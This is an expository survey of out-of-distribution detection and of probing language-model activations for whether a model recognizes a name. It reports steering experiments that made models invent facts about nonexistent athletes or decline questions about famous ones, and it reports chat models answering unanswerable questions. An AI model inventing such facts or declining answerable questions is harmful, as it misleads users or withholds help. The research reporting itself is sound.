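Some features vary widely within a class and others hardly at all, so the same distance can be ordinary along one feature and extreme along another. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this by scaling each difference by the spread of the data. Suppose two points each lie 2 units from a class mean, one along a feature with a variance of 4 and the other along a feature with a variance of 0.25. Their squared distances are

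$$\frac{2^2}{4}=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2^2}{0.25}=16.$$

The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, and the second is four.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this distance. They computed the mean hidden state $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score of a new hidden state $z$ is

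$$M(z)=\max_c\,-(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c),$$

the negative squared distance to the nearest class, so known inputs should score high.

The formula assumes that the classes form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. If they did, the class probabilities would have exactly the form of softmax. A softmax classifier need not produce such clouds, but the assumption worked well enough in practice that assigning images to the nearest class by this distance was about as accurate as using softmax.

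Two additions improved the detector. The first changes each test image slightly to raise its score, which widened the gap between the scores of known and unknown images. The second combines distances from several layers. The table gives results for a classifier of animals and vehicles tested on images of house numbers. ODIN is an earlier method that adjusts both the image and the softmax probabilities.

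| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.899 | 68% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden state | 0.939 | 45% |
| Mahalanobis, adjusted images | 0.983 | 8% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.984 | 9% |
| Mahalanobis, both additions | 0.991 | 4% |

The plain distance beats softmax confidence but needs the additions to match ODIN. Lee and colleagues tuned those additions on 1,000 known images and 1,000 of the house numbers, and a system in use would not have the house numbers. When they tuned on deliberately distorted versions of known images instead, FPR@95 rose from 4% to 24%. For a network trained on 100 classes, it rose from 8% to 58%.

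### Nearest neighbors, relative distance and normalization

A mean describes a class poorly if the members of the class form separate groups. Suppose six training examples of a class lie at −3.1, −3, −2.9, 2.9, 3 and 3.1 on one feature. Their mean is 0 and their variance is about 9. A new input at 0 gets a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the smallest possible, although no training example is near it.

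The nearest-neighbor score of Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2022) avoids this problem. According to *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025), the score uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example and drops some of the assumptions behind the Mahalanobis score. With $k=2$, the input at 0 has a distance of 2.9, while one at 3.05 has a distance of 0.05. However, the system has to store the training examples and search them for every new input.

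Linderman and colleagues report that no method did best on every dataset in OpenOOD, a public set of image benchmarks. The results also depended on which network supplied the hidden states. For vision transformers, a common type of network, the Mahalanobis score and a variant called the *relative Mahalanobis score* did best.

The relative score subtracts the squared distance to the data as a whole from the squared distance to the nearest class:

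$$\text{relative distance}=\min_c \mathrm{MD}_c(z)-\mathrm{MD}_0(z).$$

$\mathrm{MD}_c$ uses the class mean and the shared within-class covariance, while $\mathrm{MD}_0$ uses the mean and covariance of all the data. Subtracting $\mathrm{MD}_0$ from $\mathrm{MD}_c$ cancels the effect of features that are unusual but unrelated to class.

For example, suppose cats and dogs have the same average brightness, with a variance of 1, and differ on a second feature, where cats average −3 and dogs 3. The variance of the second feature is 1 within each class and 10 overall. A dog that is 4 units brighter than average in a photograph, but has the average dog value on the second feature, has a squared distance of 16 from "dog". So does an unknown animal with average brightness and a second feature of 7. But their squared distances from the data as a whole are 16.9 and 4.9, and subtracting these gives relative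 distances of −0.9 and 11.1. A detector that uses relative distance can therefore accept the bright dog and flag the unknown animal, even though both are equally far from "dog".

Linderman and colleagues proved that, when classes are large, equal in size and have widely separated means, the relative score closely follows the log-odds that an input belongs to a known class under a statistical model that always allows for new classes. However, the score assumes that every class has the same spread. They compared the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and found that their spreads differed much more than chance would explain. A score that uses one covariance for all classes will therefore tend to reject unusual members of varied classes and accept outsiders that lie close to classes with little variation.

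In 2025, Müller and Hein proposed another fix for the Mahalanobis score, called feature normalization. It divides each hidden state by its length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), and differences in length no longer add to the spread. But this can also remove useful information, since Vaze and colleagues found that known classes produce longer hidden states than unknown ones.

### From images to documents

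A model that summarizes or translates has no classes from which to compute means, so Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, treated all the training documents as one class. They averaged the final hidden states over the tokens of each input, and separately over the tokens of each output, and fitted a Gaussian to each set of averages. For the relative score, they subtracted the distance to a broad sample of web text from the distance to the training data.

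Their summarization model had trained on BBC news. The table shows how well several scores distinguished BBC articles from other sources (AUROC).

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publications | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
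| Mahalanobis, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

All the distances worked almost perfectly on Reddit stories and dialogues, which differ from news in subject and style. News from other publishers was harder to detect, especially from the input alone. The output may have helped because the model often failed in recognizable ways. For example, it often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

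In English-to-French translation, the relative input score reached 0.96 on the Koran and on information technology texts, but only 0.39 on legal texts. About 49% of the distinct words in the legal texts also appeared in the training data, the highest share of any test set. The model still translated the legal texts well, so accepting them was the right decision for a user who cares about translation quality.

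Ren and colleagues also asked people to rate summaries, then measured how closely each score's ranking of the summaries matched the human ranking, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Across all sources, the correlation was 0.385 for the relative output distance score, 0.300 for token probability, and 0.415 for the two combined. But among BBC articles alone, it was only 0.053 for the distance score, compared with 0.256 for token probability.

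The distance was therefore mostly useful for separating sources on which the model did well from those on which it did badly. It was almost no help in predicting which BBC articles the model would summarize badly. A question about Wilson Brown is more like one of those BBC articles than like a chat dialogue, because its subject and form are ordinary and the model lacks only the answer.

### What averaging hides

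Averaging over tokens can erase the difference between two texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts in which each token is represented by two numbers. The known texts have tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the unknown ones have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance measure based on the averages can separate them.

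Their method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to emphasize. For a learned direction $w$, it replaces the plain average of the token states $z_s$ with a weighted one:

$$\bar z=\sum_s a_s z_s,\qquad a_s=\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot z_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta\,w\cdot z_t}}.$$

The method then measures how far $w\cdot\bar z$ lies from the corresponding value for the training data, and sums the squared differences over many directions. With $w=(1,1)$ and $\beta=1$, the known texts in the example give about 1.93 and the unknown ones give 0. With $\beta=0$, all tokens get equal weight and the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance between plain averages.

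Hofmann and colleagues repeated the summarization and translation tests and also tested Pythia-160M, a small general-purpose language model. For Pythia, the reference was the Pile, the public text collection it was trained on, and the unfamiliar texts were 4chan posts, company reports, articles about long COVID, clinical notes and tweets. The table gives the average AUROC and FPR@95 over the sources in each test. The distances use the input's hidden states.

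| Score | Summarization | Translation | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.638 / 63% | 0.723 / 77% | 0.776 / 59% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.884 / 40% | 0.710 / 80% | 0.678 / 76% |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.804 / 61% | 0.710 / 80% | 0.653 / 90% |
| AP-OOD | 0.989 / 5% | 0.748 / 75% | 0.867 / 56% |

AP-OOD had the best averages in all three tests, although Hofmann and colleagues used samples of other text to choose its settings. Its advantage was large only in summarization and with Pythia. The Pythia test is the closest to how a chatbot is used, and even AP-OOD accepted more than half of the unfamiliar texts there at the standard threshold. The plain distances did worse than token probability. The Mahalanobis score separated tweets almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98) but ranked 4chan posts as more familiar than the Pile (AUROC 0.35).

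Distances are quick to compute. For a batch of 32 documents, the Mahalanobis score took about 0.5 milliseconds and AP-OOD took about 6.6 milliseconds, while writing the summaries took about 35 seconds.

Averaging could be a particular problem for names. If each word and the question mark in "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" is one token, the name accounts for two of the eight tokens. If an unknown name shifts the states of those two tokens by some amount and leaves the rest unchanged, the average shifts by a quarter of that amount, which contributes only a sixteenth as much to the squared distance as the full shift would. The tokens after the name may change too, however, because a language model computes their states from everything before them.

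### Unusual inputs can lie closer

A distance measure can also rank unfamiliar inputs as closer to the training data than familiar ones. Saghir (2026) studied this problem in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* using Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Saghir used nine features to describe each text's *trajectory*, meaning how its hidden states change from layer to layer. Saghir then fitted a Mahalanobis distance to 200 to 250 ordinary texts per task and tested whether toxic messages, hate speech, spam and attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules lay farther from the ordinary texts.

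Some apparent successes of distance scores came from text length. One score, adapted from a method for checking generated answers, distinguished spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530. The trajectory distance did not lose accuracy on spam in this way. On new hate speech examples of similar length, however, its AUROC was 0.444, worse than guessing, even though a simple classifier trained on labeled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine features.

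The reason is that a distance from the mean depends on a group's spread as well as its position. Suppose ordinary texts lie at −3, −2, 2 and 3 on one feature and hateful ones at 1 and 1.5. The ordinary texts are centered on the reference mean of 0 and the hateful ones are not, yet every hateful text is closer to 0 than any ordinary one. In general, a group's average squared distance is

$$\text{(squared distance of its center from the reference)}+\text{(its variance)}.$$

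This gives about 1.6 (1.56 + 0.06) for the hateful texts and 6.5 (0 + 6.5) for the ordinary ones. In the real data, too, the hate speech was centered farther from the reference but was less spread out.

Saghir then moved the hateful texts apart in feature space, without moving their center, until the two groups had equal spread. This raised AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545. For spam, which started with the larger spread, equalizing the spread lowered AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. The difference in spread explains some of the failure, but equalizing it cannot serve as a fix because that requires knowing which group each text belongs to.

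The reversal also appeared in further tests on other data, with the method fixed in advance. AUROC was 0.467 for toxic comments on news sites and 0.435 for ironic tweets. A nearest-neighbor distance on the same features also ranked the ironic tweets backward, at 0.415, so dropping the Gaussian assumption did not help. Normalizing the features to equal length raised the AUROC for toxic comments to 0.521, but the uncertainty range still included chance.

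The reversal is far from universal. Of ten other comparisons, five were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. But a developer who has only examples of known inputs cannot tell in advance whether unfamiliar inputs will score higher or lower than known ones. Saghir also tried flagging texts whose distance was unusually large or small for the reference data, much like the typicality test for likelihoods. This raised detection of toxic comments to chance level but worsened detection of spam and of attempts to bypass safety rules.

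### Whether a distance could detect an unknown entity

These studies test whether a distance can distinguish one source, subject or style from another. None of them compares known entities with unknown ones. The tests most relevant to predicting how well a distance would work on names are those where the two groups of texts are very similar.

Saghir ran several such tests with a nearest-neighbor distance on averaged final hidden states. The distance distinguished sports news from world news with an AUROC of 0.904. On questions from bank customers, with 50 kinds of request treated as known and 27 as unknown, it reached only 0.573. The bank questions share a subject, style and form, but differ in what the customer wants. Two questions that differ only in the footballer's name are even more similar.

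The form of a question could also affect the distance more than the entity does, because the distance reflects every feature that varies little in the reference data, even features irrelevant to whether the model knows the entity. If the reference data consists of well-formed trivia questions, a misspelled text message about Chopin might lie farther away than a neat question about Roman Lewandowicz, an invented footballer. A system that abstained on large distances would then decline the question about Chopin, which it could answer, and make up a birthplace for Lewandowicz.

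Measuring at the last token of the name, instead of averaging over the prompt, would remove some of this interference, but unknown names still might not lie farther away. Known names may produce very different hidden states because the model recalls different facts about each, while unknown names may produce similar states because it recalls nothing. Unknown names could then be closer than known names to the average known name, which would reverse the expected ranking, as with the ironic tweets. This is a conjecture, but a test with the controls described earlier could settle it if the researchers decide before looking at the results whether a larger distance indicates a known or an unknown name.

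### What to measure the distance from

For an image classifier, "the training data" is a definite set of labeled pictures. A chatbot has learned from a large share of the web and then from several further rounds of training. Hofmann and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear what counts as familiar, and that the data are so broad that it is hard to find text outside them. Saghir avoids the question by defining "unfamiliar" relative to the inputs a system normally receives, even if the model saw similar text in training. Several reference sets are possible, and a large distance means something different for each:

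| Reference set | What a large distance suggests |
|---|---|
| A sample of the original training text | The input is unlike most text on the web |
| Prompts from later training | The request has an unfamiliar subject or form |
| Normal inputs to one application | The input is unusual for that application |
| Questions the model answers correctly about entities | The entity may be unknown, if subject and form match |

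A random sample of training text is of little use for recognizing entities. Suppose 100 documents in a corpus of a billion mention a certain composer, and distance is measured from a random sample of 100,000 documents. The expected number of sampled documents that mention the composer is 0.01, so the sample would almost certainly contain no more about this composer than about an invented one. Any difference between their distances would have to come from how the model represents the two names.

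The last option in the table fits the problem best. To build it, someone would label entities by checking the model's own answers, as Ferrando and colleagues did, and store the hidden states of questions about the known ones. The set should include obscure entities that the model knows, because a set of only famous names could make every obscure entity look unknown. It should also cover different types of entity and the ways users phrase their questions. Both the labels and the set would be valid for only one model.

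The main advantage of distance scores is that they need no examples of the unknown. This advantage largely disappears for entities, because testing a model on many names will also turn up some it knows nothing about, and invented names are easy to add. A classifier can then learn from both groups which features matter and in which direction. Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate BBC articles from general web text. Using only the input, it distinguished BBC articles from CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.828 for the relative distance. Training a probe on known and unknown names applies the same idea to entities.

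## Reading from internal activations whether the model recognizes a name

A language model's hidden states indicate whether it recognizes a name, often more clearly than its answers do. Researchers have changed this signal to make models decline questions about famous athletes and invent facts about athletes who do not exist. But a model can recognize a name without knowing the right facts about the entity, and many models answer even when their hidden states indicate that the name is unfamiliar.

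### Breaking a hidden state into features

The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret, because a network represents more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to describe hidden states in simpler terms. It approximates a hidden state $x$ by a constant plus a weighted sum of fixed directions:

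$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j.$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a *feature*, and its activation $a_j(x)$ measures how strongly it is present. The autoencoder has many more features than the hidden state has numbers, but training penalizes every feature it uses:

$$\text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\times(\text{number of active features}),$$

where $\hat x$ is the approximation. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Both are exact, but the second solution needs only one feature, so training favors it. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

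### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues searched for features that respond to familiarity. They collected nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked Gemma 2 for attributes of each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They used the answers to decide which entities counted as known or unknown. They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name, when the model has read the whole name.

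Their *separation score* for an unknown-entity feature is the share of unknown entities that activate it minus the share of known ones:

$$s_j=f_j^{\text{unknown}}-f_j^{\text{known}}.$$

A feature that is active on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known players scores 0.6 for players, the difference between the two rates. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score among the four entity types, so if this one scores lowest for songs, at 0.1, its overall score is 0.1. To find known-entity features, they instead subtracted the rate for unknown entities from the rate for known ones. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers.

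In the smaller Gemma 2 model (2 billion parameters), the top known-entity feature was active on Michael Jordan, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The top unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan", the made-up film "20 Angry Men" and the made-up song "Turquoise Submarine". Every word of "20 Angry Men" is familiar, so the unknown-entity feature must respond to the combination. These examples were selected, but they suggest that a model's activations can flag unfamiliar names that a score based on familiar parts would miss.

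Token predictability alone does not explain these features, even though the words of a famous title are easy to predict. In all three models they studied, Ferrando and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.07 between a feature's activation and the token's probability on a large sample of web text.

On the 283 new songs mentioned earlier, the top unknown-entity feature was active for 53% of titles in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the 9-billion-parameter one and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The top known-entity feature was active for 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. A detector that relied on one unknown-entity feature would therefore probably miss many new songs. A probe can instead combine information from the whole hidden state.

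### Steering a model into refusing or inventing

To test whether the features affect the model's behavior, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model was reading a question. This is called *steering*, and it adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state:

$$x^{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d_j.$$

The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and produced the invented answer about Wilson Brown. The researchers also edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, which sharply reduced refusals.

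The autoencoders learned their features from the model before chat training taught it to decline. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that chat training reused the model's existing mechanism for recognizing entities.

The steering was strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. Its effect varied with strength. In one example, when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the model answered Berlin without steering, declined to answer at a strength of 200, asked for the correct spelling at 700, and started discussing a "Leo Barnhart" at 800.

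The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. *Attention heads* are components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some of them extract facts from the last token of a name. For example, two such heads promote words like "Clippers" and "basketball" for Kawhi Leonard. These heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names, which makes it harder for the model to retrieve facts it has learned.

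Effects were weaker in the two larger models. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but less clear pattern of refusals. In ten comparisons with a random feature, its top unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the name significantly more in only one, although its second-best feature did so in nine. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening the unknown-entity feature increased refusals, but strengthening the known-entity feature did not reduce them.

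Three models are too few to show that steering weakens with size, and a later result suggests otherwise. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* steered Gemma 4 12B along a single familiarity direction in one layer. Steering one way raised the refusal rate on well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and steering the opposite way lowered the rate on unknown entities from 73% to zero. The choice of familiarity direction may therefore matter more than model size.

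### A refusal that recognition switches off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how a recognized name can prevent a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a more interpretable, 30-million-feature substitute for parts of the model and traced which features activated or suppressed others. They then tested their explanations by changing the features in the original model.

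One prompt was about which sport Michael Batkin plays. When Haiku was continuing a text about him, it invented an answer, pickleball. As a chat assistant, it apologized and said that it could find no record of such a sports figure. In the assistant's case, features activated by the mention of sport promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted an apology and had the stronger effect.

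The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so they appear to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them and also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball". Anthropic called it counterintuitive that Claude declines by default.

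When the researchers activated the known-answer features, Haiku named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers' changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activations. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples are successes.

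The same circuit may explain how a familiar name leads to an invented fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the known-entity and known-answer features, while Batson's activated none of the known-answer features. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough in the question about Karpathy, the model declined to answer.

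At first sight, the two studies disagree about the familiarity hypothesis, according to which image classifiers detect unknown objects by the absence of familiar features. Ferrando and colleagues found features that become active for unknown names, which look like detectors of novelty. In Haiku, however, an unfamiliar-name feature is active unless recognition suppresses it. As a simplified model, let its activation be

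$$u=\max(0,\;b-r),$$

where $b$ is the default strength for any name and $r$ is the strength of recognition. With $b=2$, an unrecognized name such as Batkin has $r=0$ and $u=2$. A famous one such as Jordan might have $r=5$ and $u=0$, and a fairly familiar one such as Karpathy might have $r=1.5$ and $u=0.5$, which may be too weak to cause a refusal. The feature is active for unknown names, but what it detects is missing recognition.

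Gemma's unknown-entity features could work in the same way, although Ferrando and colleagues did not test this. If they do, both results fit the familiarity hypothesis, but the language model also turns the lack of recognition into a separate feature, which later layers can use to decline to answer. An ordinary image classifier has no output for "unknown", so its training does little to encourage such a feature.

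### Recognizing a name and getting the facts right

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, published in July 2026, measured familiarity and correctness on the same names. It tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on the sets of 42 famous, 42 obscure real and 42 invented names described earlier, using prompts such as "Who is Roman Lewandowicz? Answer in one sentence." Before the model had written anything, the study took measurements at the last token of the name and at the last token of the prompt; the main results are for the latter.

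One measure was a probe trained on hidden states. The other needed no labeled examples and instead measured how widely activity is spread over the units inside a layer. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$, its share of the activity is $p_i=a_i^2/\sum_j a_j^2$, and the concentration is

$$\mathrm{IPR}=\sum_i p_i^2.$$

The concentration is 1 if one of four units has all the activity, and 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 if all four are equally active. The study also used the entropy of the shares, and reported whichever measure worked better in the best layer.

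This measure of spread separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 across all models and entity types, and the probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. The table compares these results for athletes with the models' answers about the 42 famous ones. A model's answers about an athlete count as correct only if a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted all five samples. Under the lenient standard, the judge accepts answers with omissions or cut-off sentences but rejects those with significant invented achievements.

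| Model | AUROC, spread of activity | AUROC, probe | Correct, strict | Correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's activations distinguished famous athletes from invented ones, although the model never got all five answers about an athlete right by the strict standard. In a typical error, it identified a famous athlete correctly but added a title the athlete had never won. Familiarity was already near its maximum at 1.5 billion parameters, while reliability rose steeply with model size.

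The study also tested whether a probe on the model's hidden states could separate the famous athletes it described correctly from those it got wrong. In the eight comparisons with enough athletes of each kind, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, with no consistent pattern. Semantic entropy predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87, but that test also included the obscure and invented athletes, so familiarity may account for part of its success.

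Other evidence suggests that hidden states do carry some information about reliability. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Measured just before the answer began, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text it was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation" and "was not disclosed", so it seems to represent missing information in general.

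Of the 2,520 answers that models in the Bielik study gave about famous, obscure and invented athletes, only two were refusals and one was hedged. The prompts asked for one-sentence answers, which may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma 4 12B, given the same prompts, still declined in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones.

The study covers small models and one language, and each comparison has only 84 names, so small differences between results mean little. Famous and invented names are also easy to tell apart. The follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts*, therefore used 1,200 real Polish entities with widely varying Wikipedia traffic. In the Bielik models, the probe's familiarity score rose with popularity, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.57. The largest Bielik model also answered more questions correctly about popular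 entities, from 6% for the least popular tenth to 68% for the most popular.

The follow-up also tested two models before and after further training on Polish text. The correlation between familiarity and popularity rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This suggests the score depends on the text a model was trained on, not only on how names are spelled.

### Why a model answers anyway

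A model can use a signal to decline only if some later part of the network responds to it. Pythia models, for example, were trained only to continue text from the Pile and never learned to decline. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* found that probes separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.90 in Pythia models with more than 2 billion parameters. But when the models completed sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", they strongly preferred a specific place to a safe phrase such as "a region in his country", even for invented people.

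Chat models learn to decline, but many still answer too often. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters choose between answering and abstaining. Some of their questions are unanswerable because they have no definite answer, others because the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer or because one of several required documents is missing. Few are unanswerable because the model has never heard of an entity, so the results apply only indirectly to unknown names.

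Nguyen and colleagues measured each model's preference just before its first word. They compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know":

$$\Delta=z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{abstain}}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ predicts that the model will answer, and the sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. $\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions and separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. But $\Delta$ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the model answered them.

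Every component of the network adds to or subtracts from this margin. If the earlier components contribute +5 and the later ones −3, the total is +2 and the model answers, even though the later components lowered the margin toward abstention. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They kept the components whose gates stayed open or closed despite pressure in the opposite direction, typically about 5% of all components.

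Components that promote answering tended to come earlier than those that promote abstention. In the first 60% to 70% of the layers, they outnumbered the abstention components by more than two to one. Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced unsupported answers by about a third but raised false abstentions from 32% to about 42%. Even strengthening them a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers.

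When the researchers removed the components that promote answering, 32% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering and only 3% changed the other way, so the two groups do not simply have opposite effects. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also carry much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, so removing them makes the model worse at telling these questions apart.

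A small classifier trained on the contributions of these components was better than the model itself at deciding whether to answer or abstain. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of $\Delta$, and false abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. The same kind of classifier trained on randomly chosen components was right only 69% of the time, so the choice of components mattered.

Haiku, by contrast, refuses by default, and recognizing a name suppresses the refusal. The difference may come from the models or from the questions. An unanswerable question about familiar things contains many known names, which would suppress the refusal in a circuit like Haiku's.

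Gemma 4 12B provides more direct evidence that recognition and refusal are separate steps. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity score in the middle layers barely predicted which ones the model would decline to describe, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The refusals were much easier to predict from later layers. Reading the familiarity signal directly avoids relying on those later steps.

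### Finding invented names in long answers

A model can also introduce an unknown entity itself, for example by citing a nonexistent court case in a long answer about law. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag such inventions while the model is writing. They had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each name, date and citation in thousands of long answers and mark whether it found support. These labels contain errors. When the researchers planted false details in correct text, the procedure caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

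The probe gives every token $i$ a probability of belonging to an invented entity,

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)}},$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state at that token. The score of an entity is the highest probability among its tokens. A plain average would work less well for something like "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong.

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. "Share caught" is the percentage of invented entities that a method flags when it also flags 10% of the supported ones. The adapted probe adds small trainable adjustments to the model's own weights.

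| Method | Long answers, AUROC | Long answers, share caught | Trivia answers, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Adapted probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

On long answers, a probe trained on trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than one trained on long answers. Training on long answers and testing on trivia lowered AUROC by less than 0.05. A developer who cares about long answers therefore needs labeled examples of them, even though short ones take much less work to label.

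The labels for these probes mark whether details are correct, not whether the name in a question is familiar. An invented birth date for a famous person therefore counts as a hallucinated entity. The probes also worked on text written by another model, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC, so they cannot depend only on whether the model that wrote the text recognized a name. They may use the reading model's own knowledge, or detect the kinds of detail that models tend to invent. They can miss false connections between two real entities, because neither entity is invented.

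Obeso and colleagues also used an adapted probe to stop an answer and output "I don't know" instead as soon as any token's score exceeded a threshold. On a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Stricter thresholds raised accuracy on the questions it still answered, but those strict enough to meaningfully reduce invented answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use.

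### Building a probe for unfamiliar names

A probe for names in questions is simpler to build, because each example needs only one label and the model does not have to finish an answer before the probe can run. It does require access to the hidden states, which commercial services usually do not provide. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect famous, obscure and invented names of several types, and label each as known or unknown by checking the model's own answers about it.
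2. Put all the names into the same questions, using several different wordings.
3. Run the model once on each question and save the hidden state $h$ from every layer, both at the last token of the name and at the last token of the question.
4. For each layer and position, train a logistic regression, which finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$ is close to 1 for known names and close to 0 for unknown ones.
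5. Choose the layer and position on a second set of names, and measure AUROC on a third set that played no part in training or in this choice.

In the Bielik study, the hidden state at the last token of the name separated the groups slightly better than the one at the last token of the question, but it depends more on the name's spelling. The last token of the question is farther from the name, so spelling affects the hidden state there less, but the wording of the question may affect it more.

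The final test needs new names because a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, when it has only 84 names to separate and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, as in the largest Bielik model. Trying every layer and reporting the best one inflates the score further. With shuffled labels, one in twenty repeats of the whole search still reached an AUROC of about 0.72 to 0.74 under proper cross-validation, so a result from such a search has to beat that figure rather than 0.5.

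Computing the AUROC of token count alone checks for the effect of name length. It reached 0.68 for Bielik's athletes. The follow-up chose invented names that matched the lengths of real ones, which lowered it to between 0.49 and 0.52 under the tokenizers of all four model families. If the names are already fixed, comparing only those with the same number of tokens also controls for length. The letter-based classifier described earlier similarly checks for the effect of spelling.

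Training a probe on one wording of the question and testing it on another shows whether the wording affects the result. Bielik's questions about people began with "Who is" and those about cities with "What is". Probes transferred almost perfectly between athletes, writers and musicians, but one trained on cities reached an AUROC of only 0.64 on athletes. The study then used the same neutral question, "What do you know about …?", for both cities and writers. With this wording, a probe trained on writers separated known from invented cities with an AUROC of at least 0.999 in every model. A probe trained on cities reached only 0.82 to 0.98 on writers, so wording was not the only cause of the difference.

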